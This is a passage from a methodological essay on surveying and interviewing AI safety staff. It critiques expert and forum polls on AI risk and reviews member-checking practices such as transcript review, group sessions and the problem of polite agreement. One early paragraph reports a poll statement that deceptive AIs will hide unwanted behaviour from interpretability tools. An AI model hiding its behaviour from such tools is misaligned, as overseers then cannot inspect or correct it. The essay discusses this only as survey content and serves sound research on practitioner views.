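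Lempel could make this objection only because CaML had published the names. Nobody can raise it about the 59 summit attendees or Bo and colleagues' 93 respondents, who were anonymous and probably more candid as a result. A named panel suits questions that experts can answer openly with little risk to themselves.

The panel's specialisms explain less of the disagreement about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Among forum readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was close to neutral (+0.4), and some members wrote that it would depend on how developers trained the model. But the panellists' answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Even if CaML had drawn the 14 panellists at random from a large group of experts, that group's true average could plausibly lie between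 about −1 and +2.

The forum readers were a selected group too. CaML advertised the poll on the forum LessWrong and to readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, but people could vote only on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also sat on the expert panel, so he helped recruit the voters CaML compared him with.

### A wider sample of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people outside the AI safety community as well as within it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Severin Field, who later led the interviews on automated AI research, emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% responded, giving a sample of 111. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded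 the survey.

Very few safety researchers took part. The paper describes the 111 respondents as 66.3% academic, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety and 8.1% other. These percentages can't come from 111 people, but they match a group of 86 with eight in safety. The paper also gives safety researchers' average agreement with nine statements. All nine averages are multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven safety researchers rated the statements.

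On a scale from 1 to 5, these safety researchers gave the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" an average of 1.57, while academics gave it 3.27. The two groups surely differ, since people who consider the risks overstated rarely make a career of reducing them. The size of the difference is much less certain, because there were only about seven safety researchers, most of them probably from the same fellowship.

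Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably many more, because the 63% includes people who had heard the name.

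Respondents who knew the term were less likely to consider the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field's own experiment gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the cause. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of which warned about powerful technology and one of which was an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, so the experiment doesn't rule out Field's explanation.

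### Predicting what colleagues think

In an older survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) tested whether alignment researchers know their own field. They collected answers from about 125 people for AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. They recruited almost entirely by posting on LessWrong and promised $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The donations they list total $3,720, enough for 93 people, so some of the 125 may not have been eligible or may not have chosen a charity. About 60% had been in the field for less than two years, although 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

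Respondents first rated statements of the form "I think X" and later rated "I think the community believes X". Berg and colleagues then compared the average prediction with the average opinion. The two matched well for research directions. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, and they expected the community to rank these directions the same way.

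Respondents mispredicted the community's views on other questions. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They also expected their colleagues to regard research that makes AI more capable as incompatible with alignment research, but most disagreed. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community values high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic or the ability to collaborate.

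Berg and colleagues took the successful predictions as a sign that researchers have well-calibrated models of their field. But the average prediction can match the average opinion even if nobody knows what their colleagues think. Suppose three people rate interpretability at 5, 3 and 1, and each assumes that everyone else shares their opinion. Both averages are 3. A better test would score each person's prediction separately and check whether it was more accurate than repeating their own opinion. Berg and colleagues published the anonymised data, so other researchers could run this test.

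Respondents' successful predictions show that evaluations are popular, but respondents could still be wrong about whether evaluations will make AI safer. Berg and colleagues warn against using the ranking as a reason to abandon theory. The match between predictions and opinions also can't show that the sample represents the field. Respondents were predicting their own group's opinions, so LessWrong readers could predict one another perfectly while staff at AI companies thought something else.

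The failed predictions are ambiguous for the same reason. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, but Berg and colleagues could check the predictions only against the people who completed the survey. Respondents may have misjudged their colleagues' views on AGI, or they may have been right about the wider field, with the colleagues who expected AGI soon too busy to respond. The opinions are also out of date, because AI has changed a great deal since early 2024.

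Interviewees in the study by Field, Douglas and Krueger generally said that their colleagues agreed with them. The failures are still a reason to treat such claims with caution, especially about timelines, where the AE Studio respondents seem to have been wrong about their own community.

### Wording that changes the result

Surveys of similar groups of AI researchers can produce very different headlines. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 and reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% were most worried about existential risk.

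The two results are compatible, because a respondent can agree that researchers should be concerned while caring more about other problems. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). These statements are compatible too, since someone may think that the media exaggerate a danger that experts should still study.

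O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and coded the written answers. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but expects mass unemployment will probably write about jobs. The total for "existential risk" (3.4% of answers) also depends on the coding, because the codebook has separate codes for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). All five together would give at most 12%, and many of these answers may have nothing to do with extinction. The 3% figure is much less reliable than the broader conclusion that most AI researchers put more ordinary problems first, which would hold even at 12%.

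Undefined or differently defined terms cause similar problems. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable and deliberately left the term undefined, and 51% agreed that it is. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The summit organisers defined it as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their definition includes physical jobs such as barbering and building, and one attendee would have given dates one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer work.

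A definition doesn't help if respondents interpret it differently. One summit attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a serious possibility, and not necessarily a bad outcome. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The median of 25% combines estimates of different events, so a policy brief would be wrong to call it the experts' probability of extinction.

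CaML's polls are unusually helpful here because respondents explained their votes in public comments. The first round, published as *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), included a statement about what "robust alignment" requires. Tidmarsh told a respondent that the term was deliberately vague so that people could apply their own idea of how hard alignment is. He defended a similar choice in the second round, where "AI consciousness" research meant roughly whatever usually goes by that name. Vague terms are defensible in a question about which research people support, but they work badly in a prediction, because two people who agree on what will happen can still vote on opposite sides.

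Vasco Grilo made this complaint to CaML, saying his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He recommended making the questions precise enough for a forecasting website. An organiser replied that adding detail might make the poll less accessible. Another respondent had changed one answer considerably after learning from a comment what the question was supposed to mean.

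Agree-or-disagree statements have a further problem, which is that people with opposite views can give the same answer:

| Statement | Survey | What the answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | Field | Someone who thinks that safety work slows progress, and is glad of it, has to disagree |
| "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining" | Brazilek and colleagues | People disagree if they think later training is enough, or if they think no current method will work |
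| "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community" | CaML | A note asked people to agree if they thought either animal or digital suffering was neglected |
| The community should direct more or fewer resources to a given risk | Summit organisers | Some may want to expand all the work, others to divide a fixed budget differently |

The response scale can be ambiguous too. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* asked people to treat the percentage of agreement as their credence, meaning how probable they considered the statement. This makes sense for "Current AIs are capable of suffering" but little sense for whether compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes, which is a question of values. In the first round, Dawn Drescher gave maximum agreement to a statement about competition between AIs destroying most of the future's value. Drescher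 considered the suffering that might result far worse than the loss in the statement, but less than certain, so the vote combined how bad the outcome would be with how likely it was. CaML also acknowledges that a vote in the middle could mean a balanced opinion or no idea at all.

The compassion question had the strongest agreement of the second round, at 89%, and CaML saw this as broad support for the values it wants AI systems to have. But the question included no trade-off. Few people will say they oppose compassion, particularly when the organisation asking has the word in its name, and some may agree out of courtesy. Asking whether developers should accept a less obedient model in exchange for a more compassionate one would have been much more informative.

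Careful academic surveys also have such problems. To measure how imminent people considered each of the four risks, Bo and colleagues asked, "What is the likelihood that this has already manifested?" The average answer for human extinction was above the lowest possible score, even though extinction has not happened. Respondents must have had something else in mind, perhaps the early signs of misaligned goals that the scenario also mentioned. Governance researchers gave higher answers across the four risks. Bo and colleagues link this to their habit of anticipating risks before they materialise, but the question asked whether the risks had already materialised.

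Researchers could catch many of these problems by asking a few practitioners to explain aloud what each question means before the survey goes out. CaML similarly added clarifying notes in response to its panel's feedback, but only after the panel had answered, so the experts and the forum readers did not answer quite the same questions.

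## How member checking is done and what it changes

An evaluator who reads a write-up of her own interview may spot mistakes that nobody else could. Researchers can share their work with participants in several ways, such as emailing a transcript or holding a meeting about the findings. The material they share limits what participants can check.

In the example of the 20 evaluators, nine said that release schedules limited their testing. Member checking can test what the evaluators said, what they meant and, to some extent, how many of them had the same experience, but not whether the finding holds for evaluators in general or whether teams really test less before a release. Most of the evidence on the results of member checking comes from health research, education and software engineering, so it applies to AI safety staff only by analogy.

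### Transcript review

In transcript review, the researcher sends participants their interview transcripts and asks them to correct them. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, counted the changes participants made. They had interviewed 51 senior people in Canadian health care, including government representatives, medical experts and advocates, about policies on screening for colorectal cancer. A professional typist transcribed the recordings, and one of the researchers corrected each transcript against the recording. She then emailed it to the participant, inviting them to "review it and send any corrections" within two weeks.

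Twenty-two people responded. Six had nothing to change, and 16 returned revised transcripts with 342 changes between them:

| Type of change | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected a transcription error or filled a gap | 39 |
| Added a detail, such as a name, that the participant had not remembered | 11 |
| Corrected a detail that the participant had got wrong | 6 |
| Tidied or clarified the wording | 204 |
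| Removed a statement | 39 |
| Added a statement | 43 |

Only 56 of the changes, about one in six, corrected or completed a word or a fact. Hagens and colleagues had already caught the vast majority of transcription errors by listening to the recordings. They suggest that researchers who only want an accurate transcript should do the same and then ask specific people a few specific questions. Listening can't catch errors like the six details that participants themselves had got wrong. If an official names the wrong doctor, the transcript will match the recording, and probably only the official can notice the mistake.

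In transcript review, participants can check the wording and clarify ambiguous remarks. But most of the people who revised their transcripts changed them so that they no longer matched the interview. For example, an evaluator might replace "we stopped after eight days" with "we completed the evaluation on a revised schedule". Both sentences are her own, but the researcher can't code the second as a test cut short.

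The revisions also left Hagens and colleagues with 16 transcripts containing statements that interviewees had reconsidered and edited, and 35 containing only what interviewees had said on the day. If the edited transcripts in such a study sound more cautious, the researcher may mistake the effect of editing for a difference in opinion between the two groups.

Seven participants removed statements, mostly opinions, and three of them made 33 of the 39 deletions. Two of the seven removed comments that Hagens and colleagues considered particularly important or controversial, and the study's ethics rules required the researchers to leave these comments out of the analysis. The participants may well have meant what they originally said, so a procedure intended to improve the data made it less complete. But two participants added substantial new insights.

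Field and colleagues offered a transcript to any participant who asked for one. But transcription could take up to 48 hours, and participants also had 48 hours to adjust their answers, so anyone who waited for the transcript may have had little time left to make changes.

### Approval of quotations

Researchers can instead send participants only the passages they plan to publish, preferably with their interpretation of each. For *More than technical support* (2023), a study of staff who run physics teaching laboratories, one of the researchers emailed such passages to four interviewees and asked whether they were comfortable with the anonymous quotation and whether the interpretation was accurate. All four replied. Three wanted cleaner wording, and one of the three also wanted a clearer interpretation.

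Checking a few sentences takes minutes, which may be why everyone answered, whereas some of the Canadian interviewees found their transcripts too long to read carefully. But approval covers only the quoted passages. An evaluator who receives only her quotation can confirm that she said it, and if the researcher includes the interpretation, she can also confirm that she meant it, but neither answer is evidence for a count of how many interviewees held that view.

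Researchers can also test their understanding during the interview. Interviewers for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), a study of how much say different groups have in AI, restated what they had heard and asked, "Is that a fair interpretation?" Interviewers can do this with every participant, and it takes almost no extra effort. It may also be the only check available. None of the 26 participants in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) agreed to be contacted again to verify transcripts or interpretations, so the researchers relied on clarification during the interviews. But participants can only confirm what the interviewer understood at the time, not the codes and themes that the researcher may choose months later.

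### A second interview

A second interview gives participants more to read and more opportunity to object. *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview* (Koelsch, 2013) reports second interviews with five first-year college students who had described unwanted or confusing sexual experiences. Each student read Koelsch's write-up of her own case. Koelsch then asked whether it was accurate, whether it treated her fairly and respectfully, and whether she objected to the interpretation.

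A follow-up interview is a good way to check what a participant meant, because the researcher can ask about a vague answer. If an evaluator says that the write-up "isn't quite right", the researcher can ask which sentence is wrong and what should replace it. These interviews also take time and money. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) point out in *Member checking* that the researcher has to renew consent, pay for further transcription and analyse the new material, and may lose touch with some participants in the meantime.

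The delay can change the answers too. In an earlier study, Koelsch returned to her participants after more than a year, and one of them found her own voice unfamiliar. The participant had changed in the meantime, and she didn't accuse Koelsch of misquoting her. Koelsch argues that researchers shouldn't expect people's views to stay fixed during a project.

Several new generations of AI models can come out in a year, so participants will often have changed their forecasts for good reasons. The interviewer should ask two questions: "Is this what you meant in January?" and "Do you still think so?" If a participant answers yes to the first and no to the second, the original finding accurately records their view in January, and the new answer is a second observation with its own date.

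Some researchers show participants the findings from the whole sample. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve interviewees read a 15-page report and then discussed every finding in an individual interview. They generally found the results consistent with their experience. One added that colleagues had talked about some of the findings "in the corridors and during lunches" but had never confronted them openly. This is more useful than simple agreement because it suggests that others in the organisation had noticed the same problems. It is still one person's account, but the researchers could ask others about it.

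Researchers sometimes interview participants a second time for reasons other than checking the findings. In *From member checking to collaborative reflection*, researchers gave clinicians a plain-language summary of a study they had taken part in and asked how best to communicate the results and put them into practice. The researchers did not intend to change the results. This seems a sensible use of busy professionals' time, but a paper shouldn't present such conversations as validation.

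### A group session

In a group session, a researcher presents the findings to several participants and then invites discussion. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined why healthcare organisations are slow to install security updates. One of the researchers presented the findings for 20 minutes to 16 people who attended the meetings about these updates, and to an executive director of one of the two organisations. A 40-minute discussion followed. The researchers asked whether people agreed with the findings, which causes of delay they had met most often, and which causes or strategies were missing.

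A group session is better than a written transcript for checking how widely participants share an experience, because people who work on the same process can correct one another's accounts. For example, two evaluators from the same team who remember a shortened test differently might work out together whether the launch date moved before or after they decided to stop. A dated log would still be better evidence than their agreement, and some people may keep their doubts to themselves if a senior manager is in the room.

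A group session also reveals who took part. That may not matter when everyone attends the same weekly meeting, but it could break a promise of anonymity to evaluators from competing AI companies. Separate sessions for each company would not solve the problem, since an evaluator may worry more about being identified by her colleagues than by strangers.

For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how their teams supervise code written by AI, then discussed the preliminary findings with four of them. These four confirmed some claims and qualified or contradicted others. They also suggested new examples and better framings, several of which the paper uses. The changes probably improved the paper, but they mean that the participants checked a draft and not the published version, and a check validates the final text less when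 it changes more of the findings.

Stolze and Strässle later used an AI model to compare every quotation with the transcripts and found that they had attributed several to the wrong participant. Discussing the main findings with participants is unlikely to catch such errors, and checking quotations against the transcripts requires little if any help from them.

### Synthesised member checking

Birt and colleagues wanted a check that would work with a large sample. They had interviewed 63 people with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, about how they first noticed a change in their skin and decided to see a doctor. Their method, synthesised member checking, has five steps:

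1. Write a short summary of the findings from the whole sample in plain language, with quotations and space for comments.
2. Ask someone who knows the participants' circumstances whether it is appropriate to contact them.
3. Send the summary and ask whether it matches the participant's experience and whether they would like to change or add anything.
4. Collect the replies, record who answered and how fully, and add the comments to the data.
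5. Code the comments with the existing codes, include anything new and report cases that contradict the findings.

Birt and colleagues' summary was four pages long, with one theme on each page. The covering letter said that the results were not final, which gave participants permission to disagree. After consulting specialist nurses, Birt and colleagues left out 13 people, of whom two had died, seven were too ill and four had uncertain addresses. They posted the summary to the other 50 and got 28 back. Sixteen of these had substantial comments, eight had brief ones and four had none.

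Nearly everyone agreed, but when asked whether people sometimes think a change in their skin isn't serious enough for a doctor, one patient wrote, "not in my case". Another answered no, but added that the chaotic, rushed atmosphere at the doctor's surgery was a deterrent. Birt and colleagues took this comment as support for a different finding, that problems with health care discourage people from seeking help. That is a fair reading of the comment, but the patient had still rejected the statement on the form.

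The form's wording made it hard to test how many patients shared an experience. One statement was that most people were not actively checking their skin, but a patient can't know whether the other 62 checked theirs. A reply of "not in my case" also doesn't contradict a statement about what people sometimes think. The replies show that many patients recognised the general picture, but they can't confirm how many had a particular experience.

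Member checking would be much more useful for studies of AI safety staff if the researcher also asked each participant about their own experience, for example, "In the past year, did a release date shorten a test you worked on?" Without answers from the 11 evaluators who didn't mention release schedules, the number affected could be anywhere from nine to 20. If eight of the 11 answer the new question, three with yes and five with no, the range narrows to between 12 and 15. The researcher should ask the question before presenting the summary, because some participants may say yes after reading that others did.

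Birt and colleagues used their summary to collect new information. Eleven patients had said in interviews that a health professional had at first reassured them about their skin, so the researchers included a question for everyone about what information would have helped them keep an eye on their moles. Some wanted leaflets or websites, and others said they would not have looked for anything further.

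Researchers who study software and security professionals often use a similar method by email. *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), a study of automated programs that post messages in software projects, sent participants a summary, while *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) sent a questionnaire about the findings. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), a study of engineers' use of AI tools, and *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) sent a draft of the paper. *Four presumed gaps in the software engineering research community's knowledge* (Prechelt, 2019) also sent participants a complete draft.

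| Study | Sent to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prechelt | 54 people, of whom 10 reacted | Two quotations corrected, small clarifications, no objection to any conclusion |
| *Don't Disturb Me* | 21 people, of whom 10 replied | General agreement; suggestions added to the theory |
| *Engagement in Code Review* | 20 people, of whom 16 replied | Nearly all agreed |
| *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* | All interviewees | Some clarifications, no disagreement |
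| Usman and colleagues | All 23 interviewees | Several clarifications and small refinements |

Participants did not overturn a main conclusion in any of these studies. The researchers may have understood them well, or the participants may have had little reason to object.

Prechelt's check tested a conclusion based on what interviewees had not said. At a software engineering conference, he asked mostly senior researchers what keeps the world's software from breaking down. Nearly everyone who commented on the complexity of software agreed that it is complex, but none of them defined complexity, and Prechelt concluded that the field has an underdeveloped understanding of it. Half of the interviews lasted between four and ten minutes, so people may not have thought to offer a definition. The draft gave them a second chance to refute him with a good one. Nobody did, but 44 of the 54 did not react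 to the draft at all.

The same test would suit a study that found, for example, that evaluators never mentioned a plan for handling a model that failed a safety test. A participant whose team had such a plan could easily say so.

### Why AI safety staff are more like the officials than the patients

The Canadian interviewees spoke about organisations they worked for or dealt with, and about policy decisions that other people might dispute. A colleague who recognised a remark could hold it against them. The melanoma patients mostly described their own skin and decisions, with no employer to consider. AI safety staff are in a similar position to the Canadian interviewees. They discuss colleagues and employers in a small field, their remarks may influence policy, and they could lose a job or access to a model for giving a candid opinion about a company's testing.

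They are therefore likely to edit and delete their statements when they see them in writing. If 20 evaluators behaved like the Canadian interviewees, about nine would respond to a transcript, about three would delete something and perhaps one would delete an especially important comment. Confidentiality agreements could lead to more deletions, or to fewer, because people used to them may avoid saying anything sensitive in the first place.

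The comparison is imperfect because the number of deletions depends on what the researcher sends as well as on who receives it, and the two studies sent different documents. Patients who received a four-page summary had no transcript to cut. Senior officials might have agreed with a summary as readily as the patients did, and the patients might have cut embarrassing passages if they had received transcripts.

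Deletion can distort a count even if every remaining transcript is accurate. If one of the nine evaluators removes her complaint about deadlines, the finding becomes "8 of 20", although her experience has not changed. She may only have worried that colleagues would recognise her phrasing. Researchers could offer alternatives to deletion, such as paraphrasing the passage or counting it without quoting it. Participants who still want to remove a statement completely should be able to.

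The second step of synthesised member checking also needs adapting. The nurses protected patients from receiving a letter about cancer at a bad time. Some AI safety staff may need similar care, especially red teamers who work with disturbing material. A manager would be the obvious person to ask about them, but asking would reveal that they had taken part. It would be safer to ask participants at the end of the interview whether, when and at what address they want to hear from the researcher. A private address is preferable, since Hagens and colleagues warn of serious harm if a transcript reaches the wrong person.

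### Can participants judge an analysis?

Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, who introduced the four criteria for judging qualitative research, called member checking the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility" (quoted in Lane and Bourdo, 2026, *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*). According to Koelsch, they thought so because many qualitative studies have to begin with an accurate understanding of how participants see the world. Asking the participants seems a natural way to check that understanding.

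The methodologist Janice Morse recommended against member checking in 2015. She argued that participants may not recognise themselves in a finished analysis, because it combines many interviews and describes them more abstractly than any participant did. For example, an evaluator who got fewer test runs than she wanted might reject the theme "release dates determine how deep testing goes" because none of her tests stopped early. The theme could still be right, since it also covers reductions in the number of runs. According to Lane and Bourdo, Morse also thought that disagreement puts the researcher in an awkward position, and that the researcher's training should outweigh the participant's opinion of the analysis.

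Birt and colleagues accept that analysis moves away from the original interviews, but argue that if a study aims to understand people's experiences and perhaps change practice, those people should still be able to see their experiences in the results. This seems right for a summary written in ordinary language. If evaluators can't connect a theme to anything that has happened to them, the researcher may have explained it badly, or the theme may be too abstract to help anyone improve testing.

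Morse's objection is weaker for AI safety staff in one respect, because many of them are researchers used to judging whether data support a conclusion. They can criticise a theme's definition or suggest an alternative explanation, but the researcher running the study, who has read all the interviews, can still judge better how often the pattern occurred.

David Thomas reviewed the literature on member checks in 2017 and found little evidence that they improved research findings. He considered them unlikely to be relevant to studies that develop general theories. But he thought they could be useful for getting permission to use quotations or case studies, and when researchers can't guarantee anonymity. The last point applies to much of AI safety.

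Evidence is scarce partly because researchers report so little about their member checks. Birt and colleagues note that publications seldom devote more than a sentence to how a check was done and what came of it, and reviewers can't find improvements that nobody reported. Even the detailed figures from Hagens and colleagues measure changes to transcripts, not whether the study reached better conclusions. Measuring that would require comparing the conclusions before and after the check with independent evidence, such as official records.

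Nevedal and colleagues list the belief that qualitative research requires member checking among ten misperceptions. They argue that participants often lack the preparation to judge results that the researcher has anonymised, combined and taken out of context. Participants may also ask for changes that amount to a new point of view, and busy front-line staff often have no time to read what they are sent. Nevedal and colleagues suggest asking for clarification during the interview and, in longer projects, holding follow-up conversations at intervals.

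Their guidance rests on published criticism and the experience of six researchers, not on a comparison of studies with and without member checks. They oppose requiring member checks but accept them if researchers explain their purpose, mention them in the consent documents and describe what they did with the comments. Journal reviewers would therefore be wrong to reject a study of AI safety staff only because it had no member check, although they could reasonably ask how the researchers made sure they had understood participants.

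Lane and Bourdo defend member checking, one as the researcher and the other as a participant. John Lane spent nine months observing an elementary school where Karmin Bourdo, the principal, was introducing an improvement programme against considerable resistance from some of her teachers. When she read Lane's case study, she corrected a few minor facts. She also objected that its description of how she had chosen a leadership team made her seem not to value the teachers she had left out, such as those who taught art and physical education. She explained that the budget covered only a handful of people and that the programme was about reading.

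Bourdo admitted that she had probably never told Lane in the interviews that she valued those teachers' contributions, so her comment added information that he could not have found by rereading the transcripts. Morse's objection doesn't address this benefit of member checking, because a participant who is a poor judge of an analysis may still know something that would improve it.

Even so, Lane and Bourdo conclude that accuracy alone would probably not have justified the effort. The changes were small and did not alter the main explanation. They consider the check worthwhile because it also gave Bourdo a say in how Lane portrayed her. This is a single case, written up by two people who got on well. Bourdo was also the only participant who asked to read the full case study, and Lane admits that he often secretly hopes participants will decline.

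The ethical argument for member checking holds even if checking doesn't improve the findings. An evaluator may find that a published paper describes her as having "stopped testing early", and her colleagues may guess who she is. She has good reason to want to see that description before publication, even if it is accurate.

### When a participant disagrees

Researchers should decide how they will handle objections before they ask participants to check the findings. Birt and colleagues planned to return to the data if patients didn't recognise their experiences in the findings. They warn that researchers who lack the time or willingness to do further analysis may waste their participants' time.

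Factual objections are usually the easiest to resolve. If an evaluator says that testing lasted ten days, not eight, the researcher can check the recording. If the transcript is wrong, the researcher should correct it. If the evaluator misspoke, the researcher should use the right number and keep a note of the original. An evaluator may also say that her team stopped because it had already found the dangerous ability, not because of the launch. Unless something else in the interview contradicts this, the researcher should remove the code "test cut short before release" from that interview and recount, which may reduce the number of evaluators with that code from nine to eight.

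In other cases, the researcher should report both interpretations. Lane's draft described how the leadership team at Bourdo's school chose a reading practice to work on. One literacy coach thought the choice was haphazard, with somebody suggesting a topic and the others seizing on it. Bourdo said she had deliberately held back so the teachers would feel the decision was theirs. Lane kept both accounts, and the difference between them helped explain conflicts later in the year. Nevedal and colleagues similarly advise researchers to consider that a disagreement may reveal several legitimate interpretations rather than an error.

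An evaluator and her manager could disagree in the same way about why a test was shortened. The evaluator might have felt that the launch left her no choice, while the manager believed the team had enough evidence. Both can be right about their own reasons. But if they give different dates for when testing stopped, at least one of them is wrong, and a researcher who presents the dates as two perspectives is avoiding a question they could answer from a log.

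Sometimes the researcher should keep the analysis despite a participant's objection and explain why. An evaluator may insist that release dates never affect testing, but she can speak only for the tests she knows about, and her objection doesn't cancel what nine other people said. The researcher should keep the finding and report that one participant rejected it, with her reasons. The same applies if a participant accepts the facts but dislikes how they make her employer look. Koelsch cites the psychologist Ruthellen Josselson's view that a participant who helps interpret the text is one more interpreter and doesn't own the final account.

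Researchers can still let participants withdraw their own words. The evaluator may remove her own remarks from the study, but not anyone else's. Participants are more likely to accept the distinction if the consent form explains it before the interview.

Keeping an analysis that a participant objects to can have personal consequences for the researcher. The sociologist Howard Becker, whom Lane and Bourdo discuss, thought that researchers must be prepared to accept the consequences when their accounts displease people. In a field as small as AI safety, the displeased participant may later review the researcher's paper or sit on a hiring committee. This gives the researcher a reason to soften a finding and call the change a correction. Publishing a short list of the objections in general terms, with the response to each, would make such softening easier to notice.

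## Polite agreement

Most people who reply to a member check agree with the findings, as nearly all the melanoma patients did when Birt and colleagues sent them a summary. Some recognise their own experience in the findings. Others may agree because they like the researcher, assume she knows best or want to get back to work. Polite agreement is agreement of this second kind, whether or not the finding is right.

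Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety practitioners agree out of politeness. The evidence comes from opinion surveys, psychology, health research and tests of new technology, so it can show why the problem arises but not how large it is among AI safety practitioners.

### Why people endorse findings that are wrong

Some people agree with almost any statement. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes a survey experiment from the 1970s in which one random group of Americans read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group read the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and about 57% with its opposite. Nobody can consistently believe both, so the two figures should total at most 100%. They total 117%, which means that at least about 17% would have agreed with whichever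 statement they got.

Agreeing is also less work than disagreeing. An evaluator who receives a long report in the week before a launch can write "looks right to me" in ten seconds. To disagree, she has to find the faulty passage, work out what is wrong with it and perhaps take a call from the researcher.

Courtesy and deference affect people's answers more when the interviewer has a stake in them. For *Yours is Better!* (2012), Nicola Dell and colleagues conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore, India, about competing pieces of technology. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. Participants preferred the interviewer's version even after the researchers had made it obviously worse.

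Participants in a member check also know whose work they are judging, but this probably affects AI safety staff less. Many evaluators are more senior than the PhD student who interviews them, and their job is to criticise other people's evidence. Deference between participants may be a bigger problem. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* describes group sessions from a conservation project in which older men and people in leadership positions often spoke more, while women and younger participants tended to defer.

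Finally, a statement can be so vague that it fits anyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later gave them all the same sketch, presented as an individual result. He had compiled it largely from an astrology book. One line described the reader as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The students rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

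Interview findings can also be general enough to fit almost anyone. "Evaluators feel torn between thoroughness and speed" would describe most people who work to deadlines. Evaluators could honestly endorse it whether release dates ruin every test at their company or lose them only an afternoon a year.

### Agreement that is hard to interpret

A published sentence such as "participants endorsed the findings" can hide a complicated conversation. Madill and Sullivan (2017), in *Mirrors, portraits, and member checking*, analysed difficult moments in three recorded member checks by experienced psychology researchers. One participant, whom they call Tom, had read a psychoanalytic case study of himself. He compared it to a snapshot, said there is always more to a person than one analysis captures, and wondered whether the researcher had read too much into what he said. When the researcher nevertheless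 told him that he seemed to be "endorsing the analysis broadly speaking", Tom answered, "Broadly speaking yeah yeah."

The researcher had proposed the verdict himself, and Tom only had to go along with it. Tom also suspected that his own criticism might be a psychological defence, which shows how a theory can discourage disagreement. A study of AI safety staff could have the same problem if it claimed that people who deny feeling pressure have got used to it, because an evaluator who rejected this claim would appear to confirm it.

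After observing psychiatric emergency teams in southern California for six months, the sociologists Robert Emerson and Melvin Pollner presented two draft papers about them and expected clear feedback. According to Gobo (2021), in *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation*, the audience of 35 included about ten people from the clinic concerned. Some agreed with the papers, and others disagreed partly or completely. But many responses neither accepted nor rejected the account, so Emerson and Pollner could not tell whether they supported it. Some listeners didn't understand the academic language, and some thought that the papers' criticism threatened the organisation's existence.

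Emerson and Pollner (1988), in *On the uses of members' responses to researchers' accounts*, still considered such sessions worthwhile because an intense discussion can reveal something new about an organisation. This seems right, but it makes the session a source of new data rather than a test of the findings. If evaluators at an AI company respond to a finding about release dates by asking who else will read the paper, the researcher learns something about the company but very little about whether the finding is correct.

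Silence is even harder to interpret than vague agreement. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* studied why staff in a hierarchical health system hesitate to speak up. The researchers sent all 17 participants short summaries of how their accounts were being interpreted, and nobody asked for a change. They recorded this but did not assume it meant agreement, a sensible caution because people who hesitate to speak up at work may also hesitate to correct a researcher.

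### Three member checks in software engineering

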